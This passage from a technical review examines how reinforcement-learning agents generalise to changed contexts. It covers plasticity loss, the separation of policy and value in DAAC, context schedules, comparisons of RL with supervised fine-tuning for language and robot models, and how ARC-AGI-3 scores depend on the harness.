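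They tested this explanation by training networks on altered images for 700 passes and then on the correct set for another 800. They measured how useful the early features were by freezing them and training only a new final layer on the correct data. Early features that gave an accuracy of around 30% did little harm to the final network, while those that gave around 60% caused a marked drop in its test accuracy. Further training is likely to replace features that are nearly useless, but it may leave partly useful ones in place.

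This result also counts against another explanation, that early training had left the networks less able to learn. If it had, the networks with the least useful early features should not have recovered so well.

### Plasticity and generalisation

Plasticity is a network's ability to keep learning from new data. Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, measure it by giving a network a small new task and training it for a fixed number of steps:

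$$\text{plasticity} = \frac{L_{\text{before}} - L_{\text{after}}}{L_{\text{before}}}$$

where $L$ is the network's error on the task. If the error falls from 0.5 to 0.1, plasticity is 0.8. If a later test lowers it only from 0.5 to 0.4, plasticity has dropped to 0.2.

A network that has lost plasticity does badly even on its training data, whereas the networks in the image experiment did badly only on test data. Juliani and Ash (2024), in *A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning*, looked for both problems in agents trained with PPO. The agents collected blue jewels and avoided red ones in small mazes, which they received as symbolic maps. Training had ten rounds, with 100 mazes at a time. Between rounds, Juliani and Ash shuffled the squares of the map, replaced the mazes with new ones, or added new mazes to the old ones.

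They compared agents that kept their weights throughout with agents that started each round with a new network. Keeping the weights appeared to hurt training performance when the squares were shuffled, a visual change like reordering a robot's sensors, and when the mazes were new, a change of states. With only five runs per method, their statistical tests found a clear difference only for the shuffled squares, so the evidence for new mazes is weaker.

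The tests with shuffled squares also show whether a remedy that restores training performance restores test performance too. The table compares each method with starting from scratch. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the two methods performed equally well.

| Method | Training mazes | Test mazes |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the weights, no remedy | Worse (p = 0.04) | Worse (p = 0.02) |
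| Layer normalisation | No clear difference (p = 0.45) | Worse (p < 0.001) |
| Penalty on large weights | No clear difference (p = 0.94) | Worse (p = 0.02) |
| Penalty on moving away from the initial weights | No clear difference (p = 0.90) | No clear difference (p = 0.995) |

Layer normalisation, which keeps the signals inside a network on a steady scale, fixed the training problem but not the test problem. Penalising distance from the initial weights appeared to fix both. These comparisons use each method's change in score since its own first round, so a method that generalised unusually well at the start had more room to decline. With so few runs, a moderate difference could still exist where the results show no clear one.

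Juliani and Ash got their best overall results by combining layer normalisation with a method that moves all the weights a millionth of the way towards a new set of random weights after every update. These two methods and the penalty on moving away from the initial weights were also the most effective on CoinRun, where the agent sees images.

Bordne and Biedenkapp more recently tested non-visual tasks, but addressed a different question. They trained simulated robots on numerical readings and added random noise to either the readings or the actions. Noisy actions make the dynamics less predictable. In runs of a million steps, replacing the agent's networks with new ones every 200,000 steps improved the final return of a four-legged robot and a humanoid, but not of an easier two-legged walker. The advantage grew with noise in the readings but not with noise in the actions. In the hardest settings,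 the agents failed mainly because their value estimates grew uncontrollably, and gradual loss of plasticity mattered less.

Bordne and Biedenkapp measured whether agents could learn a noisy task at all, not how they performed in new contexts. *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity* (2026) likewise presents a theory of plasticity loss and a remedy that it reports improves learning. *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026) links plasticity loss to exploration. An agent that learns better will often score higher in new contexts too, but the maze results are a reason not to assume this.

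### Why a shared network memorises levels

Many agents use one network both to choose actions and to estimate values. Raileanu and Fergus (2021), in *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that this encourages memorisation. Their example is two levels of Ninja, a Procgen game in which the agent gets 10 points for reaching a goal on the right. The levels begin in equivalent situations, but one takes 24 steps to finish and the other 50. The best first action is the same in both, but with a discount factor of 0.99 the starting values are about 7.9 and 6.1.

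The agent can't see the whole level, so nothing relevant on the first screen shows how long the level is. But one level has a black background and the other a blue one, so a network can predict both values by learning that black means "short" and blue means "long". The policy then depends on features that distinguish the backgrounds, and may behave badly on a new background.

This problem would arise even if the agent had all its training data from the start, because the network has to predict something that depends on the level. Distilling the agent into a fresh network wouldn't remove the cause if the new network still had to perform both tasks.

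Training two entirely separate networks is not enough, because learning to predict values helps the policy network find useful features in the first place. Without that help, agents barely learned some of the games. Raileanu and Fergus instead train the policy network to predict the advantage, which is how much better or worse an action is than the policy's usual behaviour:

$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

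Suppose an action in Ninja wastes one step and the agent otherwise plays as before. The action's advantage is about −0.08 in the short level and −0.06 in the long one. The values at the start of the two levels differ by 1.8 points, but the advantages differ by only 0.02, so the network gains little from memorising the length of the level.

This method is called DAAC. IDAAC adds an invariance constraint that hides elapsed time from the policy. The table gives average scores over the 16 Procgen games, with PPO set to 100.

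| Method | Training levels | New levels |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 100 | 100 |
| UCB-DrAC (image augmentation) | 118.9 | 139.7 |
| PPG (partly separates policy and value training) | 144.5 | 152.2 |
| DAAC | 131.0 | 162.3 |
| IDAAC | 132.2 | 163.7 |

DAAC scored lower than PPG in training but higher on new levels, as one would expect if it memorised less. Hiding elapsed time added 1.4 points, well within the variation between runs. Raileanu and Fergus also tested two variants of DAAC on four games. One kept the networks separate but had the policy network predict the value instead of the advantage. The other used a single network to predict both the value and the advantage. Both variants did worse than DAAC on new levels, so neither separating the networks nor predicting the advantage accounts for the whole gain.

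### Do these results extend beyond images?

The evidence for DAAC and most of the evidence for ITER come from image-based tests. Some of the gains may come from handling Procgen's new layouts. None of these experiments isolated a change in dynamics or reward, so extending the results to those changes is an inference.

The inference is stronger for changing data, because a robot that receives numerical readings also has an improving policy and shifting value targets. It could therefore keep features from early training that are only partly useful. For instance, if it drives slowly at first, it may learn a braking rule that ignores friction, then patch that rule as it speeds up.

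It is less clear that separating policy and value would help. In Ninja, the length of the level affects the value but not the best action. Friction affects both the value and the best action, because a robot on a wet floor takes longer to arrive and has to brake earlier. If the policy and value share a network, learning to detect friction to predict the value could therefore help the policy too.

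### Environments that change during an episode

Most methods for handling changed dynamics assume the context stays fixed, so an agent can keep refining one estimate. If the floor changes midway, old measurements become misleading. Suppose the delivery robot estimates the strength of its steering by averaging its last ten measurements, and the true strength drops from 1.5 to 0.5. Five steps later, half the measurements still come from the old floor, so the estimate is 1.0 and the robot steers half as hard as it should. Averaging only two measurements would correct the estimate sooner but make it more sensitive to noise.

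A change of colour during an episode differs from a change in dynamics because the best action in each state stays the same. *Disentangling Latent Representations in Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning* (Haket, 2025) covers both kinds of change, gradual and abrupt, in agents that learn from images. Haket trains the agent to use the order of its observations to represent each cause of change separately, and reports better generalisation to unseen conditions in several environments.

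*Dynamic Context Scheduling* uses changes within an episode only as a training method. All its test contexts stay fixed, so it doesn't measure how well an agent copes with a floor that changes after deployment. In one schedule, the context follows a wave:

$$c_t = c_0 + A\sin(\omega t)$$

where $c_0$ is the context at the start of the episode, $A$ the size of the swing and $\omega$ its speed. A pole that starts at 0.55 metres with $A = 0.2$ would vary between 0.35 and 0.75 metres while the agent balances it. Other schedules drift at random, jump at random moments, or combine jumps with small random steps (a "Lévy walk").

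The researchers trained agents with PPO on three tasks, varying the length of a pole, the position of a load on a two-legged walker, or the position of a load on a racing car. All three are changes in dynamics, although the racing agent's observations are images. They tested the agents in contexts both inside and outside the training range. Each table entry gives the final score with fixed training contexts, then with the best schedule.

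| Task | Context hidden from the agent | Context given to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Pole, varying length | 410 → 463 | 429 → 468 |
| Walker, load moved forwards or back | 92 → 131 | 31 → 151 |
| Car, load moved sideways | 104 → 592 | −86 → −35 |
| Car, load moved forwards or back | 522 → 603 | −81 → −7 |

These gains are somewhat overstated because the researchers chose the best schedules using the same test scores. The choice of schedule also mattered. The Lévy walk beat fixed contexts in all eight comparisons, though once by only a point, and the wave did so in seven. Cosine annealing moves the context smoothly from one value to another. With the context hidden, it was the best schedule for the car with its load moved forwards or back, but on the walker it scored 50, compared with 92 for fixed contexts.

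Part of the benefit came from preventing a decline late in training. With the load moved forwards or back and the context hidden, racing agents with fixed contexts peaked at 834, above the best schedule's 812, but then fell to 522. Stopping training at the right time might make a schedule unnecessary here, but an engineer would have to choose that time without using the test scores. Giving racing agents the context made their final policies fail, whether or not the context varied within episodes.

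Changing contexts helps, even though changing data did much harm in the image experiment. The results probably differ because a schedule repeats much the same variation in episode after episode, so early training resembles late training. In the image experiment, the networks first learned from poor or limited data and kept features that suited that data.

Schedules add settings that an engineer has to tune, such as the size and speed of the wave, and the simulator has to support changes mid-episode. The researchers also tried an automatic search for sequences of schedules. On the pole task, it tested 240 sequences with four training runs each, and the best sequence scored 459 after retraining, compared with 468 for the best single schedule. On the walker, with half the usual training, the best sequence scored 125 and the best single schedule 119. The rankings changed considerably when the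 researchers retrained the top candidates with more runs, so three or four runs per candidate were too few to pick a winner reliably.

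## Do agents built on pre-trained language and vision models follow the same pattern?

Most of the agents described so far started with random weights and learned from a single family of environments. Some used a pre-trained image encoder, but still learned the policy from scratch. A delivery robot can instead run on a large model pre-trained on vast amounts of text and images. Engineers can then tell it about the context in its written instructions, for example that the floor is wet or that parcels now go to the archive. Whether the robot acts on this information depends partly on how the engineers adapt the model to the job.

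Engineers can train a pre-trained model further with reinforcement learning or with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce example answers or movements. Researchers disagree about how much this choice matters when the rules change.

### A card game and a city walk

Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) tested both rule changes and visual changes in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (SFT is supervised fine-tuning). In their card game, the model gets four cards and has to write an equation that equals 24, using each card's number exactly once. The jack, queen and king all count as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 at test.

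Suppose the cards are an ace, a 3, a 6 and a king. Under the training rule the king is worth 10, so $10 \times 3 - 6 \times 1 = 24$ is a correct answer. The test rule changes the context by making the king worth 13, so that equation no longer earns a reward and the model needs one such as $(13 - 1) \times 6 \div 3 = 24$.

In the second task, the model follows directions through real city streets. It trains with compass commands such as "west", but at test it must use commands such as "left" and "slightly right". It can't swap one word for another, because "left" means west when the model faces north and east when it faces south. This is like a change in the robot's controls, except that the model receives a description of the new ones.

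The new rule is in the prompt in both tasks, so the tests measure how well a model uses a known context, not whether it can discover a hidden one.

Chu and colleagues ran two visual tests. In one, they trained the model on cards with black suits and tested it on red ones. In the other, they trained it on routes in New York and tested it on 18 routes in nine cities. Only the card test is purely visual, because unfamiliar streets also put the agent in new states.

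The experiments started with Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, a model that accepts text and images, and gave it some supervised fine-tuning. One copy was then trained further with reinforcement learning (PPO) and another with more supervised fine-tuning. In the rule-change comparison, both copies used the same amount of computation. The table gives scores under the test conditions, in per cent.

| Change at test | Task | Starting point | Reinforcement learning | More supervised fine-tuning |
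|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | Cards, as text | 11.5 | 15.0 | 3.4 |
| Rule | Cards, as images | 11.2 | 14.2 | 5.6 |
| Rule | Navigation, as text | 80.8 | 91.8 | 1.3 |
| Rule | Navigation, with images | 35.7 | 45.0 | 2.5 |
| Appearance | Cards, red suits | 23.6 | 41.2 | 13.7 |
| Appearance, new streets | Navigation, other cities | 16.7 | 77.8 | 11.1 |

Reinforcement learning raised every score, and further supervised fine-tuning lowered every one. But the gains under the new card rule were small, and the model still failed about 85% of the time. The gains were larger when the appearance changed, although the tests weren't matched for difficulty. The figures for other cities match success on 3 of the 18 routes before further training, 14 after reinforcement learning and 2 after supervised fine-tuning, so the drop from supervised fine-tuning may have been only one route.

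The navigation scores under the new rule are per-step accuracies. If errors at different steps were independent, an agent with 91.8% accuracy would complete a ten-step route about 43% of the time, and one with 45% accuracy about 0.03% of the time. With images and the new commands, neither method completed more than 1% of routes.

Some details of the set-up favoured reinforcement learning. In the card game, the model could revise a wrong answer after an error message, for up to five attempts. It practised this during reinforcement learning, but the main supervised examples did not include it. When Chu and colleagues trained the model on supervised examples with mistakes and error messages, it still failed under the new rule. With the same computation, the gain from reinforcement learning under the new rule rose from 0.48 points with one attempt to 5.99 with ten.

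The supervised results with card images are also hard to interpret, because supervised fine-tuning never got much beyond 30% success even under the training rule. Its low test scores therefore partly reflect a failure to learn the game. The reinforcement learning reward penalised misreading the cards, which may help explain why the model trained with it got better at recognising them.

Without supervised fine-tuning first, the model gave long, unstructured answers and never improved with reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning also couldn't restore performance under the new rule when it started from a heavily overfitted model.

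### Can better examples close the gap?

If every training prompt includes the rule that face cards count as 10, a model can ignore that statement and still get every answer right. Following the stated rule and always counting face cards as 10 lead to the same training score, just as getting the coin and going right did in CoinRun.

In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) tested this explanation with the card game and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. To separate skill at the task from the ability to follow the new instruction, they built "fake" environments, where the prompt states a new rule but the scoring still follows the old one. A model that keeps applying the old rule should do well there, while one that has lost its skill should fail.

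A supervised Llama model scored 0.71 under the training rule for cards, 0 when face cards counted as 5, and 0.68 in the fake environment. It could still solve the puzzles, but it kept using the training rule.

Lin and colleagues then varied the stated rule during training. Separately, they replaced answer-only examples with ones that included step-by-step reasoning. The table gives the Llama model's success rates in the card game.

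| Training | Faces count as 10 | Faces count as 5 | Faces count as 11–13 | A number from 14 to 19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, answers only, one rule | 0.71 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Supervised, answers only, varied rules | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Supervised, with reasoning, one rule | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| Supervised, with reasoning, varied rules | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
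| Reinforcement learning | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.76 | 0.65 |

In Chu and colleagues' card test, varying the rules was enough to teach the model to count face cards as 5, but not as 11 to 13. The second task is harder because it also requires arithmetic with numbers that never appeared in training, so a model could fail because the instruction was new or because the numbers were unfamiliar. Examples with reasoning largely solved both problems.

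In Sokoban, reasoning alone was less effective. When numbers replaced the words "up", "down", "left" and "right", the Llama model scored 0.43 with reasoning examples and 0.95 when the command names had also varied in training. With reinforcement learning, Llama scored 0.28, but it had reached only 0.43 with the original commands. Qwen2.5-7B, also trained with reinforcement learning, scored 0.90 with the original commands and 0.69 with numbers.

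These comparisons don't test the two methods under equal conditions. Lin and colleagues didn't report a reinforcement learning agent trained with varied rules, and they chose the best version of each model partly by its test scores. The reasoning examples came from a model already trained with reinforcement learning on the same task. Lin and colleagues sampled 16 of its answers to each question and kept the correct ones, so supervised fine-tuning was copying correct answers that reinforcement learning had helped produce.

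Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, studied the effect of the amount of training data. They trained Qwen models on mathematics problems and tested them on other subjects, such as science and planning. Reinforcement learning raised Qwen2.5-7B's average score on these subjects from 33.8 to 43.8. Supervised fine-tuning on one correct solution per problem did worse, but it had less data to learn from, because reinforcement learning had generated eight attempts at each problem.

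When Hou and colleagues matched the two methods on the number of correct solutions, about 39,000, supervised fine-tuning did nearly as well as reinforcement learning. Adding about 98,000 incorrect attempts made the results equal, perhaps because many of those attempts contained useful intermediate steps. Supervised fine-tuning did better than reinforcement learning when 90% of its examples came from a model trained by reinforcement learning and 10% from a larger model.

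The larger datasets covered more of the rare methods for solving a problem, and the model used these methods more often on unfamiliar subjects. This resembles the benefit of exploration in smaller agents. But all the test questions were text, so the results don't extend directly to changed dynamics in an environment where the agent acts.

Chu and colleagues' narrower finding still holds. Supervised fine-tuning on answers under one fixed rule can make a model ignore a new rule, and reinforcement learning from the same starting point can avoid this. Lin and colleagues reproduced the supervised failure. But the supervised results depended too heavily on the examples to support the broader claim that supervised fine-tuning memorises and reinforcement learning generalises. Reinforcement learning still has the practical advantage of generating varied attempts by itself, and the best supervised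 results in both replies relied on examples from models trained with it.

### Robot arms that follow instructions

A vision-language-action (VLA) model turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. In *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned one such model, OpenVLA, to place objects on a plate with a simulated robot arm.

The supervised version learned to imitate about 16,000 demonstrations from a motion-planning program, and adding more brought no clear improvement. The other version learned from 140 demonstrations and then trained with PPO. It received a reward of 0.1 for grasping and holding the right object and 1 for placing it successfully. Both versions trained on 16 objects and 16 table surfaces, with varied positions.

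Liu and colleagues divided their tests into three groups. The vision tests used new tables or laid textures and noise over the image. The semantics tests used new objects, containers or wording, or added a second object or container to the scene. The execution tests placed the object and plate outside the area used in training, changed the arm's starting pose, or moved the object during the task.

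The table averages the success rates within each group. The last two columns show how much of its own training-condition score each version kept.

| Test group | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning | Share kept, supervised | Share kept, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training conditions | 0.78 | 0.94 | – | – |
| Vision (5 tests) | 0.64 | 0.77 | 82% | 82% |
| Semantics (7 tests) | 0.54 | 0.73 | 69% | 78% |
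| Execution (3 tests) | 0.40 | 0.78 | 51% | 83% |

Reinforcement learning scored higher even in the training conditions, so not all of its higher test scores reflect better generalisation. Visual change reduced both versions' success by the same proportion. Liu and colleagues suggest that neither method adds visual robustness beyond what the varied training tables provide. In Chu and colleagues' test with card colours, by contrast, reinforcement learning had a clear advantage.

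The largest difference was in the execution tests. From new starting poses, the supervised arm succeeded 34% of the time, while the arm trained with reinforcement learning succeeded 80% of the time. When the object jumped to a new place at the fifth step, the rates were 29% and 75%. During training, the reinforcement learning arm had moved through more of the workspace and learned to recover from failed grasps. The motion planner's demonstrations followed a narrower set of paths and probably contained no such recoveries.

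These are mostly state changes. None of the tests made the objects heavier or the gripper more slippery, so they provide no evidence that reinforcement learning helps with hidden changes in physics. OpenVLA received only one image at a time and had no memory, which would make such changes hard to infer. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one kind of task, in simulation, and that human demonstrations might have been more varied than the planner's.

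A later study, *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (2026), found much less benefit from adding PPO to a robot model that had already learned by imitation. On tests that swapped parts of the scene or changed the task, the standard model stayed within four points of its scores before PPO. The reward covered only the training instructions and scenes. If a memorised movement already succeeds there, reinforcement learning is unlikely to replace it, even though the robot is free to try other movements. Changing the imitation data gave larger gains, and these mostly remained after PPO.

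### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games that gives the agent neither the rules nor the goal. The agent sees a grid of coloured cells and can press a few keys or select a cell. Unlike in the card game, it has to infer the context, including what its actions do and what counts as winning (the reward function).

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes how it scores each completed level by the number of actions. If the human baseline is $h$ actions and the agent takes $a$, the level score is

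$$S = \min\!\left(1.15, \frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

An agent that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% for the level, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more, and an unfinished level scores 0. A score of 60% therefore doesn't mean the agent solved 60% of the games.

When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5%. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two verified scores for GPT-6 Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%. The two scores differed mainly because of the harness, the software that connects the model to the game.

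The Standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface and lets it carry forward notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's private reasoning between actions and summarises long histories. ARC Prize tested Astra with several limits on its reasoning effort.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
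| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the second harness, the amount of reasoning barely affected the score. Better memory may explain much of this, since memory also helped smaller agents with hidden contexts. At maximum effort with this harness, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

OpenAI had found a similar effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026). The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages when the history became too long. The model could still see recent moves and its brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them. Keeping the reasoning and summarising old messages raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, without any change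 to the model.

In response, ARC Prize defended its standard set-up as necessary for fair comparisons, according to The Decoder. ARC Prize now reports separate results for the Standard harness, which compares models under the same conditions, and the Provider Adapter harness, which measures what a model can do with the memory system its developer designed.

A harness can also contain strategies written by people. In a variant of one public game, a hand-built harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1%, but in another game the model scored 0% with or without it. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026) cites newer harnesses that do well on the public games. The ARC Prize Foundation doesn't count public-game scores on its official leaderboard, because those games are easier and designers can tailor a system to them. Astra's verified scores come from 55 games that ARC Prize does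 not publish.

### What the game scores leave open

Even a near-perfect score doesn't measure the effect of reinforcement learning. ARC Prize tests commercial models through an interface that hides their training and internal workings. A gain could come from reinforcement learning, a larger model, better pre-training data or supervised examples. ARC Prize didn't test a version of Astra from before reinforcement learning, and the March leader is a different company's model.

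Practice on similar games is another possible explanation. The ARC Prize Foundation believes leading models trained, intentionally or not, on material resembling its two earlier benchmarks. In one test, Gemini 3 correctly used those benchmarks' colour code even though the prompt hadn't mentioned it. A high score alone can't rule out that Astra trained on games like those in ARC-AGI-3, but none of this is evidence that it did.

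The games also can't show which kind of change a model handles best, because each new game changes the images, rules, states and goal all at once. They are deterministic and wait for the player to act, so they don't test situations such as a robot occasionally skidding on a floor. To isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, researchers would need to train copies of one model with and without it, then test them with the same harness on games that change one thing at a time and don't state the new rule.
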